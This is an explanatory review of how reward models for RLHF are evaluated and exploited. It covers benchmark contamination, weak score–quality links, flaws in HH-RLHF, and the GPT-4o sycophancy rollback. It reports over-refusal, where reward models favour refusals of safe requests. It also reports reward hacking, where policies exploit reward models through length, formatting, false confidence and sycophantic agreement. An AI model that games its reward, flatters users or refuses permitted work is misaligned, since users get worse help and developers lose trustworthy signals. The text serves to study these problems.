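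For their later models, Liu and colleagues removed any training example that shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, then repeated the search with shorter sequences and with the answers included. This kind of search would miss a translated or thoroughly reworded prompt. RewardBench 2's prompts were unseen until Malik and colleagues published them, so later training data could include them.

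Developers may also tune their models to a popular benchmark even if none of its test data has leaked into training. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of six newer scores |
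|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 80.9% | 62.2% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4% | 60.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1% | 70.2% |

Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a starting model or had very similar training data, so the leaderboard was much less varied than its length suggests. Malik and colleagues found another sign of tuning to the benchmark. For reward models they had trained themselves, scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed fairly closely, but the agreement was weaker for other teams' models.

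A benchmark score also doesn't measure how well a reward model judges skills that the benchmark leaves out. Many assistants now call external tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 pairs of correct and incorrect tool calls, where the mistake is often a single value, such as five players instead of six. Most of the reward models they chose for high RewardBench scores did poorly on these pairs, while the large language models acting as judges all scored above 80%.

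### Whether scores predict a better assistant

The best evidence that benchmark scores are useful comes from best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had one 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average test score of the answers it picked was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The Factuality score was the strongest single predictor. But six of the seven tests have answers that a program or an answer key can check, so the result is stronger evidence about picking correct answers than about picking pleasant ones.

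Benchmark scores were more weakly related to the results of reinforcement learning. The starting policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. In the PPO runs with 17 reward models, those with very low benchmark scores produced poor policies. But reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the DPO level, apart from those with the mismatched model family or prompts described earlier. Other benchmarks predicted the PPO results no better. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

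Other studies also find only a loose connection between benchmark scores and the quality of the resulting assistant. *UXBench Pro* (2026) reports that the two correlated weakly in RMB's experiments, which measured accuracy on pairs. Ma and colleagues say that their personalised benchmark predicts results much better than an earlier one, but its rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. With six reward models in the comparison, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance.

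One reason for the gap is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case, the push that training gives to an answer y is

probability of y × [ reward of y − the policy's average reward ]

A reward model's mistakes about answers that the policy almost never writes have little effect. RewardBench 2's answers come from 20 models, and many are answers that a given policy would rarely write.

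Some reward model errors can help training. Suppose a policy writes a poor answer 35% of the time, a middling one 60% and an excellent one 5%, and their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.35. Training pushes the policy towards each answer by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.09 for the middling answer and 0.03 for the excellent one. The policy therefore moves towards the middling answer, where it can get stuck for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the middling answer 0, the average falls to 0.05, the push towards the excellent answer rises to about 0.05 and the push towards the middling one becomes negative. This reward model would score lower on a benchmark but train the policy faster.

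Shang and colleagues proved their results for a simplified policy with a single prompt. They then designed accuracy measures that count harmful mistakes more heavily, and tested them on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. These measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

Accuracy can also be misleading when a judge reaches the right verdicts for the wrong reasons, which RightDiff's training was meant to prevent. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a model trained for judging, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge. On pairs from three benchmarks, the two models' accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points. They then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained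 with RRM-32B collapsed.

RRM-32B gave reasons that missed the real difference between the answers in 59.0% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. For example, it praised bullet points where the better answer was the more sympathetic one. The gap was similar on the other benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so it is unsurprising that its own rate was the lowest. Results from two reward models also can't show that bad reasons caused the collapse, but benchmark accuracy did not predict it.

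### HelpSteer3: the better score and the weaker policy

Wang and colleagues found a clear reversal in their experiments with HelpSteer3-Preference. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct separately with their English reward model, their multilingual reward model, and an older NVIDIA reward model.

| | Before training | English | Multilingual | Older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model on RM-Bench | – | 79.9% | 82.4% | 70.7% |
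| Reward model on JudgeBench | – | 73.7% | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Policy on Arena Hard | 62.4 | 87.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 |
| Policy on WildBench | 52.5 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| Characters per Arena Hard answer | 3,020 | 10,203 | 2,946 | 3,558 |

The multilingual reward model scored highest on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it improved least on Arena Hard and WildBench, which are both built from real user requests. The older reward model scored far lower on RM-Bench, yet its policy came second on the other two benchmarks. The differences on Arena Hard are much too large to be due to chance.

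Style preferences probably explain much of the reversal. On RM-Bench's normal comparisons, where the styles match, the English and multilingual reward models were almost equally accurate, at 85.7% and 85.4%. The multilingual model's lead came from the hard comparisons (80.0% against 71.1%), while the English model did better on the easy ones (92.1% against 86.5%). So the two models judged content about equally well, but the English model scored length and formatting more highly. Its bias toward longer answers, described earlier, grew when the long wrong answer also had headings and lists. In those comparisons, it chose the short correct answer only 54.9% of the time, against 76.7% for the multilingual model.

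The training data already contained a mild version of the same preference. In the English parts, annotators' preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 4% in the multilingual part. After reinforcement learning, the English policy's answers on Arena Hard were more than three times as long as before, and the average number of headings had risen from 0.6 to 9. RM-Bench penalises reward models that favour such features, but the same preference can raise scores on Arena Hard, where the judges are language models that tend to favour long answers.

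Length can't be the whole explanation, because the older reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 18 points while making answers only 18% longer. Its policy used about twice as much bold text and four times as many headings, so formatting may have contributed. Each policy was also trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the multilingual policy was trained on non-English prompts and then tested mostly in English. Separating these causes would require training both policies on the same prompts and comparing answers of similar length.

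Wang and colleagues defend the longer answers as useful to beginners, who can skip what they don't need. In their example, a user asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The original policy gives a tune and a short explanation. The English policy adds a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composing. Some of the added material is wrong, and a beginner would be the least likely to notice. The guide gives # as the sign for a sharp, for which ABC notation uses ^, and it labels the final note a whole note when the tune's settings make it a half note.

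### A practical procedure

No single score is enough to choose a reward model, but a developer can narrow the choice with tests that need few resources and run the more demanding ones only on the last few candidates.

1. Use public benchmarks to discard weak reward models. Compare scores on the relevant subjects, and look at RM-Bench's hard comparisons separately. Small differences mean little. RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts with precise instructions, so a score of 50% there has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.
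2. Search the reward model's training data for benchmark prompts. If the data aren't public, give more weight to benchmarks released after the model.
3. Build a private test from prompts like those the assistant will receive, including tool calls if it makes them. Take the answers from the policy itself, and have people who didn't label the training data choose between them. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of about 4 points.
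4. Add pairs in which the worse answer looks better. For the question about ibuprofen, set a two-sentence reply that warns people with stomach ulcers against a long, neatly formatted one that leaves the warning out. Report these pairs separately, since an average would hide them.
5. Let each remaining reward model choose among 16 of the policy's answers to new prompts. Have people compare its choices with randomly picked answers, without knowing which is which, and record the lengths.
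6. Run short reinforcement learning trials with the best two or three reward models, using the same starting policy, prompts and KL penalty. Compare the resulting policies on all their answers, then only on answers of similar length. If a policy's lead disappears in the second comparison, its reward model has mainly taught it to write more.

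## Using public preference datasets as testbeds in alignment research

Few research teams can afford private tests and blind human comparisons for every idea they publish. To show that a new training method works, they usually run it on a public preference dataset, have a reward model score the resulting answers, and compare the scores with those of older methods on the same data. Anthropic collected the HH-RLHF dataset in 2022 to train an assistant, and by October 2026 researchers had used it to train more than 500 public reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova also count over 28,000 monthly downloads of the dataset from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets.

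### A reward model in place of the human judges

Takakura and colleagues used HH-RLHF in this way in 2026 to test their method for users who see several answers and choose one. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained two reward models with 4 billion parameters, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.
2. They trained Alpaca-7B against these reward models, once with their own method and once with ordinary GRPO on a weighted sum. They repeated this for several weightings.
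3. Each trained policy answered 1,000 prompts from the dataset's validation set.
4. Two reward models with 32 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers treated these scores as the true helpfulness and harmlessness.

The larger reward models substitute for human judges. They should predict preferences better than the small ones, and the policy never trained against them, so it could not learn to exploit their particular mistakes.

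When each policy wrote a single answer, the new method did no better than ordinary training. When only the best of four answers counted, it gave a better Pareto front, as it did with eight answers and with another starting model, Mistral 7B. The best answers were selected by reward models rather than people, so the experiment supports the method only to the extent that the reward models' scores match users' preferences.

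Using reward models as judges saves a lot of labour. Comparing two methods at five weightings on 1,000 prompts produces 10,000 answers. One person would need about eight weeks to rate each answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness, at a minute per rating. Takakura and colleagues ran their experiments on a single machine with eight A100 processors, using TRL, a free library that includes the common training algorithms.

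Shared data and software also make methods easier to compare, provided the researchers control how far each policy moves from its starting model, since a policy can score higher just because it has moved further. Takakura and colleagues therefore set the same target KL divergence for every run. After each training step, they raised the KL penalty's coefficient by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below.

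Some experiments are much smaller. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) studies DPO when preference data must stay on separate devices or in separate institutions. Jiang trained a model with 82 million parameters using five simulated participants, each with 120 preference pairs. These 600 pairs, less than 0.4% of HH-RLHF, were enough to check predictions about how quickly training converges, measured from the training loss and its gradient. The experiment did not test whether the model's answers improved.

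### What each dataset is used to test

| Dataset | What the labels record | Typical use as a testbed |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | human choices, with helpfulness and harmlessness collected separately | conflict between the two criteria, and new preference methods in general |
| PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails | separate human choices for helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pair | limits on harm and methods for balancing criteria |
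| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings of four answers per prompt | general chat training with AI feedback |
| PRISM | ratings linked to information about each participant | differences between people and personalised reward models |

HH-RLHF suits controlled experiments because it has separate helpfulness and harmlessness halves. Researchers can train one model on each half and another on both, as Tanwar and Atanasova did. But the halves also contain different kinds of prompts. A reward model can therefore learn to score refusals higher on prompts that look like red-teaming and full answers higher on all others, without trading off helpfulness against harm in any single reply.

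PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset from the Safe RLHF project, makes this shortcut harder because annotators compared the same two answers on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues used the paired labels in BeaverTails, a dataset from the same project, to test RACO, their method for reducing conflict between criteria. The project also provides two models that score new answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, so a team can train and evaluate a policy without collecting any data.

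Researchers sometimes use only a dataset's prompts. In a second experiment, Takakura and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback, ignored GPT-4's ratings, and gave one simulated user a target length of 50 tokens and another a target of 150. Ordinary training on the average of the two rewards produced answers of around 100 tokens, which suited neither user. The new method produced both short and long answers. A program can measure length exactly, so this result doesn't depend on a fallible judge, but it doesn't show whether the answers were good.

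PRISM records who gave each rating, so researchers can use it to study questions that they can't study with the other datasets. Liu, Shi and Sun recommend it for studying personalised reward models and how well a model serves particular groups. It would also have suited Jiang's question about participants with different preferences. He divided existing datasets into five parts, and the preferences in those parts may differ much less than those of five real groups of users.

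### Problems with HH-RLHF's safety data

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the contents of HH-RLHF by hand and with automated tools, trained models on it, and analysed the 100 most influential papers that cite it. They found problems in how the dataset defines its concepts and in the quality of its data. They conclude that these problems can cause new harms, because models trained on the data can behave more or less safely depending on the demographic group involved.

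An average harmlessness score would hide such differences. Suppose a model refuses 2% of harmless questions overall but 20% of those that mention a particular religion. If only one question in a hundred mentions it, those refusals barely affect the average, even though people asking about that religion get a much worse assistant.

The harmlessness half can also train a model to refuse too much. Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models trained only on this half nearly always preferred a refusal, even when a request only sounded harmful. On a second set of prompts that deserved an answer, they were right only 11.6% of the time. In one example, such a model preferred a refusal to an informative reply about an email, apparently because it treated the request as a breach of privacy. Adding the helpfulness half reduced the problem but did not remove it.

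When a study uses HH-RLHF to measure safety and its judge was trained only on the harmlessness half, a policy can raise its score by declining more requests, including reasonable ones. A higher harmlessness score is therefore good evidence of safety only if the policy still answers safe questions that sound dangerous.

### Answers from models long since surpassed

The answers in these datasets come from models that were current when researchers collected the data. In the PRISM example about South Africa's president, the fuller answer came from GPT-4 and the two-word one from Flan-T5-XXL, a much weaker model. A reward model can rank such a pair correctly by favoring the answer that is far more complete. Two answers from a recent assistant may both be fluent and carefully worded, and differ only in a detail that one of them gets wrong. Accuracy on the older pairs is weak evidence that a reward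 model can detect such an error.

Old starting models can also make a method look more useful than it would be today. Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers about half the time in the Safe RLHF tests, so almost any reasonable safety training had plenty of room to improve it. Most recent chat models have already had extensive safety training. To account for this, Chen and colleagues trained both the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma models and the base versions, which lack that training. A difference is easier to see in the base versions, but results on the chat versions show whether the method adds anything to a model people might use.

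### When the trainer and the judge share labels

A large judge can detect mistakes specific to a small reward model, but not mistakes that both models learned from the same labels. If annotators wrongly favoured vague refusals, the small reward model will reward them, the policy will learn to write them, and the large judge will score them as an improvement.

The table shows how this can reverse a comparison between two methods. The figures are invented, and each gain is in points on the judge's scale.

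| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gain from a mistake in the shared labels | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Gain reported by a judge trained on those labels | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Method B improves the answers more, but the judge ranks method A first. A larger judge would not help, because by fitting the labels more closely it would also reproduce more of their errors.

Some overlap of this kind is common. It occurs in Wang and colleagues' test of transformed rewards on HH-RLHF, and Takakura and colleagues' experiment has the same weakness to the extent that its 32-billion-parameter judges learned from HH-RLHF's labels. In Chen and colleagues' safety tests, the training labels and the two scoring models came from the same project, so they probably share some errors.

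Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.1 as a judge, which strengthens the evidence because OpenAI trained it separately. However, it followed the project's instructions to put harmlessness first, so the judges' criteria were not fully independent. GPT-5.1 may also have the usual biases of AI judges. A few hundred comparisons by people who did not label the training data would be a better check.

### A harmlessness score of 0.999 before training

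A testbed can also fail because the policy's score is already near the maximum before training. Lu and Jiang included PKU-SafeRLHF in their study of criteria that get worse as others improve. The policy's harmlessness score on that dataset was 0.999 out of 1 both before and after training, whether they used a plain weighted sum or their own method, COVER.

The problem was that Lu and Jiang measured harmlessness with an existing classifier that detects toxic language, such as insults and threats. They had avoided learned preference models because errors in those models would add noise. As they explain, the classifier doesn't detect unsafe compliance. Polite instructions for making a bomb would receive a high harmlessness score because they contain no toxic language.

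The "helpfulness" score was also only a rough substitute. It was the word count divided by 120, capped at 1, so any 60-word answer scored 0.5 whatever it contained. Under COVER, this score rose from 0.39 to 0.74 because the policy had learned to write more. The experiment can't show whether its answers had become more helpful or less safe.

The nearly constant harmlessness score also distorted COVER's training. A score that hardly varies has almost no covariance with the training signal, and COVER responds to low covariance by raising a criterion's weight. The weight on harmlessness therefore rose at every step, from a third of the total to about 71%, although there was nothing to improve. Lu and Jiang report no interference between criteria on this dataset, but harmlessness could have fallen noticeably only if the policy had started using toxic language, so the result is not evidence about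 the conflict between helpfulness and safety.

### Why researchers keep using the old datasets

Despite these problems, a widely used dataset has advantages that a new one would take years to acquire. Researchers can compare a method from 2026 with one from 2023 without collecting the data again, and teams with a single processor can take part. Researchers can rerun one another's experiments and look for mistakes. The flaws of HH-RLHF are at least partly documented, while a company's private dataset may have worse flaws that nobody outside the company has seen.

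Flawed labels do much more damage to a study when they favour one of the methods being compared. For example, if a new method makes a model refuse more often, HH-RLHF's harmlessness data may favour it over a method that distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones. Wrong labels matter less in Jiang's study, which examined whether training converges faster when more participants contribute in each round, because they are unlikely to reverse that result.

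Newer datasets can't always replace older ones. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has more carefully checked labels, but its annotators skipped unsafe requests, so it is a poor choice for studying how safety conflicts with helpfulness. It makes sense to keep using the older datasets for comparison with earlier work, and to also test on a recent one before claiming that a method would improve a current assistant.

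### What to check before trusting a result

- **The score before training.** If it is already close to the maximum, the experiment can't show an improvement. The other methods should also have had room to do better or worse.
- **What the scorer measures.** A good test is to run it on answers that people have already labelled safe or unsafe, which PKU-SafeRLHF provides. If both groups get similar scores, it isn't measuring safety.
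- **Where the judge's training labels came from.** If they are the labels that trained the policy's reward model, look for a second judge with a different origin, and preferably for human comparisons.
- **Refusals of safe requests.** The study should report these separately from harmful answers, and ideally for different groups of people.
- **The number of comparisons and training runs.** The win rates that Chen and colleagues report for safety all fit fractions of 166, which suggests about 166 judgements per figure. A win rate of 53% then has a margin of about 8 points either way, so it could easily be a tie. Lu and Jiang's figures for PKU-SafeRLHF come from single training runs.
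- **How far each policy moved.** The methods should have the same starting model and a similar KL divergence from it. Even then, a result at one distance may not hold when training goes further.
- **A second dataset and a recent model.** Jiang repeated his experiments on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset with a different origin, so that his findings would not depend on HH-RLHF alone. For claims about chat assistants, the starting model should also be recent enough that the simplest improvements are no longer available.

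## Training an assistant against the reward model and finding what goes wrong

A scoring error that barely changes a reward model's benchmark result can come to affect a large share of an assistant's answers, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely even when their scores are wrong.

### How quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation with a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

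The proxy scores kept rising, but the gold scores rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, the gain in gold score was close to

- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-N
- d · (α − β · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as optimization continues. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

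Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gain is d − 0.25d², which peaks when 1 − 0.5d = 0, at d = 2. There, the KL divergence is 4 and the gold score is 1 point above its starting value. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so the best N is about 147. At d = 4, the gain is back to zero. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes where ln d = α/β − 1. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a developer can infer little about a safe distance for one method from a safe distance for the other.

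Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for N up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more labels led to better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Quality probably falls mainly because training moves the assistant away from the answers on which the reward model was reliable. If longer answers were better in the training pairs, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors in the reward model would waste some of the training but, under simple assumptions, would not by themselves make quality fall.

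*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation in RLHF, in DPO and in choosing among finished answers.

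Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( ln M, K )

They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that improvement was slow. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. The formula also implies that a developer should increase K with ln M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger K risks over-optimisation.

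The rule doesn't give a value of K that can be used directly, because it leaves out how much labels on one prompt help with another, which nobody knows in advance. The experiments also selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning uses up KL divergence faster. ln M fitted the main results almost as well as √(ln M), so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact curve.

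### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented fault. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of human judgements of long answers to questions, PPO increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the reward gain remained. The old and new answers overlapped little in length, so that figure is uncertain, but in a run with a heavier KL penalty, where the lengths overlapped more, only 15% remained.

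They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward. AI judges often favour longer answers, but this can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave even longer text and won only 48% of comparisons.

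The data is partly the cause, because the preferred answers were slightly longer on average. The reward models amplified this difference, and on WebGPT the correlation between length and score reached 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 even without an explicit preference for length in the training data, and the paper's correction lowered it only to 0.47.

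Newer models' answers still get longer during training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A developer can repeat the comparison within length bands on any policy, using human judgements instead of the reward.

### Heavy formatting

A policy can add bold text or a list without improving the content. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that people and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with more bold text and lists, and that GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links. Reward models learn these preferences from the labels.

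One test for format bias removes a particular format from an answer, keeps the content, and scores both versions. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. Over 200 pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, and one single-score reward model chose it 95.5% of the time.

Very little data can cause this bias. Zhang and colleagues removed formatted answers from a version of UltraFeedback, then added pairs in which the preferred answer differed only in its formatting. When these made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. Pairs in ordinary datasets usually differ in other ways too, so it probably takes more of them to produce the same bias.

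Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO training on the reward model's labels made it use more, even though formatted answers had been removed from the reward model's data.

### Sycophancy

A sycophantic assistant flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training against a reward model increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are over-represented among the policy's high-scoring answers. With a small amount of training, sycophancy increases whenever agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections.

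This gap comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the comparison depends on the average log-odds, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose that in nine of ten such pairs, 60% of judges choose the agreeing answer, but in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous, only 1% do. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine pairs and −4.60 for the tenth, which average −0.09. The reward model therefore scores corrections slightly higher overall.

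Judges may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should be more common when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but haven't tested it.

In one experiment, users suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made the policy more sycophantic on these prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

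A developer can run the same test before training. For example, a user with a stomach ulcer might write that ibuprofen is surely fine with food. If the reward model scores a response that agrees above one that corrects the user, and the order reverses when the developer removes the user's opinion from the prompt, the opinion is affecting the score.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

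A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of the user made the sycophancy worse.

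Offline evaluations before release looked good. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none specifically tracked sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. That test relied partly on thumbs ratings and users' choices between answers, so it could share the bias of the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data were positive, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

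By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

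OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data plausibly contributed to the sycophancy, but the accounts don't show how much of it they caused.

### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A reward model can also fail by scoring answers too close together for the policy to learn much from them. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four answers whose true quality is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A reward model that scores them 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 ranks them perfectly, but the best answer scores only 0.015 above the average, instead of 0.3. The training signal favouring that answer is therefore 20 times weaker, and a KL penalty can easily outweigh it.

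Multiplying all the scores by 20 would fix this example, but it doesn't help when a reward model separates good answers from bad ones in general but scores this policy's answers almost alike. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with *reward variance*, the spread of scores over a policy's own answers to a prompt. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

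The researchers tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating ArmoRM's scores as the true quality. They trained reward models on different mixtures of on-policy and UltraFeedback pairs, and put all the scores on the same scale. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
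|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% of pairs on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| No pairs on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true scores did worse than training on one of the learned reward models. After one epoch, real improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. Combining variance and accuracy gave a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to have low variance.

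High variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment, a public reward model with poor accuracy had the highest variance for every policy, and training against it raised its score the most, but the answers did not improve. The best reward model also changed with the starting policy. So a developer should check both the spread of scores and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers.

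### What the remedies achieve

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's outputs. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β · d · ln k to the gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with simulated labels. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive, but some over-optimisation remained, and most methods gained little after the third.

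The best results came from training each reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. Pooling the labels also gave the last reward model four times as much data as using only the newest labels, which may explain much of the advantage of pooling. The policy had only 410 million parameters, so the size of these effects may be different in a large assistant.

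KL penalties and early stopping limit how far the policy moves from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on this distance, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping sooner. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT and cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120, but the new policy won only 45% of comparisons with the old one. Neither method can be used to find where quality peaks, because the reward model's score keeps rising past that point. To find the peak, a developer has to save versions throughout training and have people compare them.

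Ensembles combine several reward models in the hope that their mistakes differ. Wolf and colleagues found that with the smallest reward models they tested, averaging the scores of models from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest model alone. With models about twice as large, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling the labels. An ensemble can't correct a preference that every member learned from the same judges.

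Length correction has produced very different results. Singhal and colleagues' length penalty made training fail on two of their three datasets. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards within each group of answers, which raised Qwen3-8B's benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average length almost the same, at 1,178 tokens. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and might make it worse.

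A correction can also appear to remove a bias that it has in fact reversed. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, retested a published method that lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts. After the correction, however, four leading reward models favoured shorter answers among those to the same prompt, and three of them did so more strongly than they had previously favoured longer ones.

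A developer who can afford new labels should therefore buy them first, then use a KL limit and saved versions to contain any remaining errors. Corrections for length are worth trying, but only if the developer also checks what else they change.

### Whether separate criteria make exploitation harder

A length penalty turns a single reward score into a sum of two criteria, quality and brevity. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty. At the highest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged.

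They conclude that the policy had moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, since the penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. A multiple-choice test showed no change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

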